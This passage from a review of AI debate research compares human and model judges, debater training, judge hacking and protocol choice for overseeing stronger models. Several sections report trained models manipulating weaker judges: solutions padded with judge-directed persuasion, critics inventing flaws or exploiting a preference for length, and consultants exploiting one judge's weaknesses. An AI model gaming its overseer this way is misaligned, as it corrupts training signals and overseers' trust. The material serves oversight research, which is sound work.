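| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044), and that result is probably less certain than it looks, because the models judged each pair of statements twice, once with the arguments in each order. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not significant (p = 0.068).

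The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. But the models began with far fewer wrong answers to correct and far more right ones to lose. Let s be the share of answers that are right before the debate, c the share of wrong answers the debate corrects, and l the share of right answers it overturns. Accuracy after the debate is

s(1 − l) + (1 − s)c,

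which is higher than s only if s is below c / (c + l). For the people in this experiment, c is 0.35 and l is 0.11, so the break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 77 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4 it is 63 percent, and for GPT-5.2 it is 97 percent.

People and Claude Sonnet 4 each abandoned about one right answer in ten. If people had started at Sonnet's 85.3 percent and switched answers at their own rates, the debates would have lowered their accuracy to about 81 percent. Sonnet's accuracy would have risen to about 47 percent if it had started at people's 41.3 percent. People would still have been more accurate than Sonnet from the same starting point because they corrected a larger share of their errors, but much of the difference between their 16-point gain and Sonnet's 6-point loss is due to their different starting accuracies. This adjustment is rough because the mistakes that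 a well-informed judge still makes are probably harder to correct, and because Sonnet's correction rate is based on five verdicts.

The researchers similarly suggest that the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, and they suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would also explain why GPT-4-Turbo gained so much from debates about stories it had not read.

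To bring the starting points closer together, each model's prompt told it to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. The five larger models then started between 50 and 54 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o to 60.9 percent, both significant gains, while the other three barely changed. Among judges with the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent, but GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 percent. A researcher's prediction of the human result would therefore have depended on which of these models they used.

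An assigned belief is also a poor imitation of a real one. The prompt included instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction.

Without an assigned belief, the three small open-weight models started with between 68 and 74 percent accuracy, and all did worse after debates. Gemma 3 4B fell furthest, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Much of the decline was due to position bias. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. Khan and colleagues found very little position bias in people who had read a debate, so this kind of failure in a small model doesn't indicate how a person would do.

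### Panels of people and confidence thresholds

Pooling verdicts helped human judges much more than it helped model judges. In Khan and colleagues' trial, four to eight people judged each question under each protocol. Adding up their confidence in each answer and choosing the answer with the higher total raised accuracy after debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, removing more than half of the errors. Pooling repeated votes by GPT-4-Turbo removed 19 percent of its errors, on a different set of questions. The researchers could not tell whether pooling mainly cancelled out lapses by individual judges or the effects of weak arguments by the honest debater.

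Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, they went from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest final accuracy of any human protocol in the study. Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Across the three experiments from which the groups were drawn, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate, 4 to 7 points less than the groups.

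Discussion did not measurably improve the accuracy of human judges. When two to four people discussed a debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite statements, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be chance. Voting did not significantly improve panels of models, but discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

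Confidence thresholds worked for people here too, but less well than on QuALITY. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3 percent for all verdicts to 74.0 percent for those with at least 75 percent confidence. Raising the threshold to 85 percent kept only 27.6 percent of the verdicts and brought accuracy to 75.0 percent. One likely reason is that the QuALITY judges could rely on verified quotations, whereas these judges could not check what the debaters told them.

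### COVID-19 claims and models with personas

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about it and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims such as "homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones". The judge could question them during three rounds.

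People were about 10 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 points for sceptics, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. Part of the overall advantage may come from how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, based on thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps better at weighing arguments, although their accuracy before reading any arguments was only about 2 points higher.

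The researchers then tried to imitate each participant with GPT-4o. They gave it a persona with that person's age, education, politics and answers about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

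Plain GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human judges on average, but it reached the same verdict as the person on only 67.9 percent of the claims. Two judges who are each right 70 percent of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model therefore matched individual verdicts only slightly more often than its accuracy alone would suggest.

The personas raised the model judges' accuracy but did not make their verdicts after debates more like people's. The judges agreed with people on 66.1 percent of claims after debates, while their higher accuracy should by chance alone have raised agreement to about 61 percent. After consultancies, personas raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two people agree about the same claim.

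### The case for and against stand-ins

The best argument for using models is that they can compare many more protocols than people can. Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time under one protocol and 70 percent under another. Detecting that difference four times in five takes about 350 independent judgements per protocol, but Carro and colleagues had only 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy. Models can cheaply narrow the choice of protocols before a human trial. Their rankings also matched people's in two of the three studies. Debate beat consultancy for both people and GPT-4-Turbo on QuALITY, and for people and all four kinds of model judge on the COVID-19 claims.

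The third study is the main argument against using models in place of human judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was no more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and most of the models did not benefit significantly from debate in a setting where people did. The risk that a model will be a poor substitute is greatest on factual questions, because it may already know the answer and so can't represent a person who doesn't. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), from the same group, used only model judges and acknowledges that they may replicate human judgement poorly, especially on subjective questions, where prior beliefs matter most. Using several models does not remove the problem. According to *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), leading model judges often agree strongly with one another, partly because they come from the same families and share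 training data.

Human and model judges may also make mistakes for different reasons. Khan and colleagues attributed only 2 percent of the wrong human verdicts after debates to invalid logic, and in another 4 percent the person had accidentally selected the answer they meant to reject. Kenton and colleagues found that nearly all the model errors they examined on logic puzzles were failures of logic. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a debate format that guards against one kind of mistake may not guard against the other.

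Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. A model that faithfully stands in for human judges would have to reproduce those errors, so a model can be a worse stand-in because it is more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues see their persona models' higher accuracy as a reason to consider such models for supervising advanced AI. That is an argument for replacing human judges, but it gives no reason to expect people to produce the same results.

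When the model is the actual judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' work on labelling answers for training, its accuracy matters more than its resemblance to people. For claims about human oversight, researchers could have people judge a sample of the same transcripts and compare the verdicts one by one, since the model and people can have similar averages and still disagree on many transcripts.

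## Judging debaters that have been optimised to win

A judge's measured accuracy holds only for arguments like those it was tested on. Once a model is rewarded for winning the judge's approval, its arguments shift towards whatever the judge tends to approve, so mistakes that were rare in the test can become common after training.

Suppose each argument a model writes for a wrong answer has a 5 percent chance of convincing the judge, independently of the others. If the model writes 16 arguments and submits the one the judge finds most convincing, the chance that the judge accepts the wrong answer rises from 5 percent to 56 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁶). In a debate, the side with the right answer can select its arguments in the same way, so the effect on accuracy depends on which side gains more.

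### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Best-of-N, which means writing N arguments and keeping the most persuasive, is an easy substitute for training because the model itself does not change. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare each candidate with a placeholder for the opponent's argument, without seeing the story, and kept the candidate it was most likely to vote for. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism, which helped less than best-of-N. The researchers applied these methods to four language models to create 20 debaters of different strengths.

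They ranked the debaters in a tournament with Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the share of debates the first should win is

w = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater is expected to win 50 percent of debates against an opponent with an equal rating, 64 percent with a lead of 100 points, and 76 percent with a lead of 200 points. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides the second time, so neither debater gained from having the easier answers to defend. The ratings depend only on the judge's verdicts, so researchers can calculate them without an answer key.

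Researchers who have an answer key can also give each debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. By the same formula, if a debater's rating is 200 points higher when it defends right answers, a judge should be right 76 percent of the time when that debater faces a copy of itself.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending right answers, and that this advantage grew with their overall rating. On a separate set of 400 questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Much of the difference in persuasiveness came from the choice of language model, and a better model also understands the story better. But the researchers report the same trend when they include only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with different values of N.

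More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, which pushed accuracy towards 50 percent, the score of a judge that always believes the consultant. The researchers suggest that models already argue well for right answers because of their earlier training, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

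In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect. They rated five debaters on 512 pairings across their tasks, using opening arguments only. On the hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. When the judge could see everything, the debaters differed less in rating and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Right answers were still easier to defend, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues called a mildly negative sign for training.

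### Training debaters through self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael changed the debater itself in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, which they trained in several steps:

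1. The model learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It then debated copies of itself. At each of its turns, one side wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. Each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward.

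Training favoured the higher-reward speech more strongly when the difference in reward was larger. For speeches with rewards r₁ and r₂, the target probability of preferring the first was 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))). If the first speech led to 70 percent confidence and the second to 50 percent, the target was about 80 percent.

After training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The judge never learned from these debates, and the rewards did not depend on the right answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge was no more accurate with them than before.

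Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for the 4-point gain, but they tested only 433 questions, so the gain amounts to about 17 questions. Even if those were the only verdicts that changed and all of them improved, a simple sign test would give a p-value of about 0.00002. The calculation must therefore use more than one verdict per question or the judge's exact probabilities, and the gain may be less certain than the p-value implies.

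Changes in the speeches make it more plausible that the debaters learned something useful. The trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the version that had only imitated transcripts. The trained consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, though this figure varied widely. In the consultant's second speech, 98 percent of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

The researchers also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the speeches. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to the judge used in their training.

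### Training a solver against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues let the debating model choose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. This model, which they call the policy, is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and plays both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The judge is a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

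The researchers compared several ways of training:

- Alice writes a solution, and the judge rules on it without hearing from Bob.
- Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge rules.
- Alice also replies to Bob's criticism before the judge rules.
- Alice works alone and earns a reward of 1 or 0 from the answer key, which gives an approximate ceiling.

When there is a judge, Alice's reward is the share of rulings in her favour and Bob's is the rest. Either player gets −1 instead if its response does not separate its private reasoning from its public answer in the required format. Bob's criticism and Alice's reply also have word limits, and the penalty grows the further they exceed them.

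To follow the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its rulings match the answer key. Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge approves, TN the wrong solutions it rejects, FP the wrong solutions it approves and FN the right solutions it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

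A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, a judge whose rulings have no relation to the truth has an MCC of 0, and one that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves 70 of the right ones and 10 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 85 percent and an MCC of 0.58. If it later approves 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77 percent, but its MCC falls to 0.24. The MCC, like macro-F1, shows this kind of decline more clearly than accuracy does.

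When Alice trained alone against the judge, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Her accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. When she trained with Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key, Alice alone | 77.3% |

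Debate therefore recovered 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, calculated as (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The formula is the same as for the QuALITY debates, but here it measures what the trained model can do without a debate rather than how accurately a judge rules after one.

The 45 percent is a rough estimate. If the published lower bounds belong to ordinary 95 percent intervals, the approximation used for Fleming's replication gives a range of about 17 to 74 percent. The researchers also counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They did only one training run with the answer key.

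Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not decline after its peak than that the peak was 2 points higher. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop training. But Alice took longer to reach her peak with Bob, partly because half of the training went to other turns and partly because the researchers had to use smaller training steps.

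### What the solver and critic learned

Without Bob, more and more of Alice's solutions contained text aimed at influencing the judge instead of solving the problem, and by 60 percent through training almost all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts, but the researchers did not see the same attempts to manipulate the judge.

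Bob's behaviour depended more on his rewards than on his instructions. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. A prompt that told him to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour.

Rewards also overrode Alice's instructions. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak. By then her solutions looked like those of a solver that had never received the instruction. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not change so easily.

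Skill at manipulating the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. With only a fifth of the training problems, the usual training patterns appeared sooner. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

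### Weaker judges and longer criticisms

To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice then learned to exploit it sooner when she trained alone. Adding Bob slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With both changes, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with the standard judge and Bob. Letting her reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose performance was already stable.

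The extra turn had this effect even though the speeches were often poor. With the weaker judge, Bob frequently invented flaws and Alice answered with emphatic language and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after her reply. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of more turns, though they acknowledge that neither player behaved as they had hoped.

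Debate can also make training worse. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge and no word limits, Bob's criticisms became much longer, and he won on almost every problem. He had learned to exploit the judge's preference for length, which untrained debaters can trigger by accident. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though Bob still occasionally dominated at 150 words.

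The limits also restrict honest criticism, since explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The post also suggests that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

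The developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob if it makes her answers better. The post compares Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. The team still considers the quality of his criticism perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work.

Another experiment suggests that the judge limits what a good critic can achieve. Using the answer key, the researchers trained Bob to say whether solutions were right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too hard to change.

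### When the judge gets worse but the solver improves

A smaller study, *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result about the judge. It trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to difficult school competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. In one version of the debate, the critic spoke once. In the other, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

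With this judge, both versions produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, though neither matched training with the answer key. But in the longer version, the judge's own accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. It was swayed by a critic that had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and that often agreed with the proposer at first before attacking in the final turn.

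The proposer could still improve because training compared its reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge approves 30 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, the judge is correct only 60 percent of the time. But a right solution earns 0.3 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right solutions. It stops favouring them if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, because all the attempts then earn the same reward.

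Wells and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the game's rules, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, has no reason to be honest, and gets the last word. They saw the same behaviour with Qwen3-30B as the judge, though it developed more slowly. In that experiment, the proposers also turned out similar across protocols, probably because the judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

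These results are less reliable than those of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. Each curve comes from one training run, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the single-model baseline. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and believe Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning for this reason. The two studies differ so much in their models, problems and rules that we cannot tell from them why the judge remained reliable in only one.

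### Does the critic need to improve too?

In the original proposal, both players improve together, so the critic keeps finding new ways to expose the solver's mistakes. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment tested whether improving together matters by optimising each player separately. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each exchange by the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

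From these scores, the researchers could calculate the effect of best-of-N without generating more text. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among 50, the probability that it is the best of n random draws is

(k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n.

With ten draws, the top solution has an 18 percent chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent for a single draw. The researchers first applied the formula to the criticisms, favouring those that most lowered the judge's score, and then selected the solutions that best withstood them. They measured how often the selected solutions were correct.

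Selecting solutions to programming problems for the judge's approval alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Also selecting the strongest criticisms made almost no difference on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the proposer reason at greater length worked better than adding a debate.

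The experiment's main results cover only 28 problems, and selection makes the estimates less precise. Gould and colleagues therefore leave open whether a stronger critic would help on harder problems or after more optimisation. A follow-up suggests that judging a solution against many criticisms helped mainly through averaging, and that choosing the harshest criticism added little.

One of the published examples shows that a convincing criticism can reach the right conclusion from a wrong calculation. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two points attached, it gives 6. A weaker criticism also arrived at 6 and concluded that the program was correct in this case. A stronger one said the answer was 4, and the judge's probability that the program was correct fell from 0.59 to 0. The correct answer is 5, because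 it takes one move to reach the first outer point and four more on average to reach the other.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in contrast, found that critics not trained with Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and concluded that training Bob is essential. The results may differ because best-of-N can only select from what a model already writes, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour that was extremely unlikely at the start, including a way of influencing the judge that works on almost every question. An untrained critic may be enough to expose errors in answers selected by best-of-N, but not those produced by a strategy learned in training. Elasky and colleagues, who found large benefits from untrained critics, did not test how well such critics work during training.

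Best-of-N is also not always cheaper than training. With three turns, Gould and colleagues needed about 52,500 responses per problem, at a cost of about $500. Wells and colleagues estimated that a complete 100-step training run with a smaller open-weight model cost about $250.

### Which judges are easiest to exploit

A judge that is good at telling right answers from wrong ones before a model is trained against it may be harder to exploit. Wang (2026) tested this without a critic in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings. Each judge saw the problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer.

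Wang measured each judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right solution than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wang set each judge's approval threshold so that it initially accepted 80 percent of right solutions. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which answered 33 percent of new problems correctly before training.

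| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted, before → late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

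Every judge accepted far more wrong solutions late in training, and none of the 12 pairings produced a clear gain in accuracy. Training with the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were probably the reason it did not improve when trained with them. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with the answer key. Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were fluent and contained an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

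Judges with a higher initial AUC accepted a smaller share of the wrong solutions they would originally have rejected (a correlation of −0.69). The relationship is too loose to predict how a particular judge will do. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same AUC, but the Qwen judge accepted 10 percentage points more of these solutions.

Wang also compared whether the gap in ability between judge and model or the quality of the judge itself better explains how quickly judges come to accept wrong solutions. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the small model than the 7B judge had over the larger one. Yet after about 26 steps, the 3B judge was accepting half of the wrong solutions it would originally have rejected, while the 7B judge took 90 steps to reach that point. This favours judge quality as the explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two formally.

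Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model, which is the case that matters most for oversight. They also test only whether a judge can resist a persuasive solver. A judge that can may still give in to a trained critic, which pushes it towards rejecting solutions.

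## Choosing a protocol from the judge's measured accuracy

A developer who wants a weaker model to judge a stronger model's answers can show the judge the answer alone, the answer with the stronger model's defence of it, the answer with one critique, or a debate of several rounds. Each addition takes more compute and gives the judge more text that may mislead it. It makes sense to start with the answer alone and add to it only when a test on questions with known answers shows that the addition improves the judge's accuracy.

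If the judge can read the whole source, answering directly from it is the best default, because all four judges in Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text experiments did best that way. If the judge cannot read the source, it needs quotations chosen by opposing sides. When nothing is hidden, a critique is worth adding if the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. Consultancy is the hardest option to justify. It suits a judge that errs mainly by rejecting right answers, in a setting where accepting wrong ones does little harm.

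### Two kinds of error in open consultancy and open debate

Overall accuracy combines false acceptances, where the judge accepts a wrong answer, with false rejections, where it rejects a right one. These errors can have very different consequences. Researchers can measure both as they would occur in use only if the stronger model defends the answers it prefers, as it does in open consultancy and open debate.

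Kenton and colleagues derived their open results from existing transcripts with assigned answers. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. In each debate, they treated the debater arguing for Gemini's answer as the protagonist and the other as its opponent. Gemini's answer was right on only 71 percent of the questions with images, compared with 84 to 88 percent of the text questions.

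Compared with open consultancy, open debate made judges much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. But the result for wrong answers comes from fewer questions than the size of the study suggests. Each task had 128 questions, and Gemini's preferred answer was wrong on only about 46 hidden-text questions, 102 other text questions and 37 questions with images.

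Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge struggles with them too. A false-acceptance rate measured with assigned answers is therefore probably too low.

### When the less accurate protocol is better

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. After consultancy, the judge accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. After debate, those rates fall to 88 and 40 percent.

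| | Accepting everything | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 800 | 800 | 760 | 704 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 200 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 84% | 82.4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of those accepted | 20% | 13.6% | 10.2% |

Consultancy is more accurate overall because it accepts 56 right answers that debate would reject, while debate rejects 40 more wrong ones. But a larger share of the answers that consultancy accepts are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, debate is better when 40k > 56, or k > 1.4.

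The threshold depends on how often the model is right. Let p be that share, let a be the drop in the acceptance of right answers when the developer switches from consultancy to debate, and let b be the drop in the acceptance of wrong ones. Debate is better when

k > pa / ((1 − p)b).

Here a is 0.07 and b is 0.20. If the model is right half the time, the threshold is 0.35, so debate is the better choice even when both errors count equally (k = 1), as they do in plain accuracy. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the threshold is 6.65. The same debate therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless each remaining wrong answer also does more harm.

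When the verdicts serve as rewards for training, false acceptances are usually worse than false rejections because they reward flawed reasoning. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers also matters. If each acceptance gives a reward of 1, right answers in the example receive 0.35 more than wrong ones on average under consultancy (0.95 − 0.60) and 0.48 more under debate (0.88 − 0.40). Debate therefore gives the clearer training signal despite its lower accuracy, as long as the judge's error rates stay stable during training.

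False rejections matter more when right answers are rare. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, a judge that rejects the one success leaves no right answer to learn from. False rejections also add work when people recheck everything the judge rejects. In the example, people would recheck 120 answers after consultancy and 216 after debate. The 96 extra checks would keep 40 more wrong answers from being accepted, or one for every 2.4 extra checks.

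A judge's instructions can change how often it accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects right ones. In their debate training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced published result without proving it, because Alice might cite results that do not exist. This rule also requires the judge to reject some right solutions that cite genuine results.

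A protocol can reduce false acceptances without making the judge reject more right answers. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, on the three pairs of models that benefited from replacing consultancy with debate, the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share that rejected a right one stayed roughly the same. One likely reason is that the critic was free to agree. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one.

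### Extra rounds and questions from the judge

The two main studies from 2024 found no benefit from longer debates. Khan and colleagues also found no benefit from letting the judge question the debaters, so Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their debates.

Elasky and colleagues tested questions from the judge again in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B and found no significant effect. Questions have a clearer purpose in consultancy, where no opponent challenges the consultant.

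Using fewer rounds and generating fewer candidate arguments saves a lot of computation. In Kenton and colleagues' standard debate, each of two debaters wrote four candidate arguments in each of three rounds, 24 in total. A single round without selection needs only two. Neither cutting the rounds nor dropping the selection significantly lowered the judge's accuracy, though the experiments could have missed a small effect.

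Kenton and colleagues call the result on rounds a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but they think training might teach debaters to use later rounds to attack earlier claims. Training experiments since then have had mixed results. In one study, a reply from the solver helped keep a weak judge's verdicts accurate, but in another, the longer debate gave the critic more opportunity to mislead the judge. One critique is a sensible default for labelling finished answers, but for training, developers would have to test the number of rounds with their own judge.

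*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains why more checking can make a judge worse. In the paper's model, a person checks details of a claim that a language model defends, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails and accepting it after enough checks succeed. Each further check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one because the language model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. The paper therefore sets separate limits on accepting false claims and rejecting true ones.

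Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time and a true claim passes 97 percent of the time. The person wants to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 85 percent of true ones. Five checks meet both targets, accepting 3.1 percent of false claims and 85.9 percent of true ones. Four checks would accept 6.3 percent of false claims, and six would accept only 83.3 percent of true ones. The pass rates for a round of debate aren't known, but researchers can measure both error rates after each round and stop at a length that keeps both within their limits.

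### How much error a safety case allows

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI research agent that a company trains through debate and runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. The company would have to show that:

- training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies;
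- a model that plays this way gives wrong answers on at most a small share of questions;
- continued training keeps the share low while the agent is in use;
- the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The judge's accuracy matters most for the limit on wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic errors, which the judge repeats on the same kind of question. If a model stands in for human judges, the company needs two limits, one on how far human judgements depart from the truth and one on how far the model's judgements depart from human ones.

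Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about human judges. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that good results in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers, and that tests for known biases will miss unknown ones. They also don't say how low systematic error needs to be.

The tolerable error rate depends on what the agent can do. If it takes 500 actions before the company resets the datacentre and 1 percent of them are bad, the company should expect five bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much damage as the agent can. The argument therefore works only if serious sabotage would take many more bad actions than the agent is likely to get past the judge, so it fails where one or two could be disastrous.

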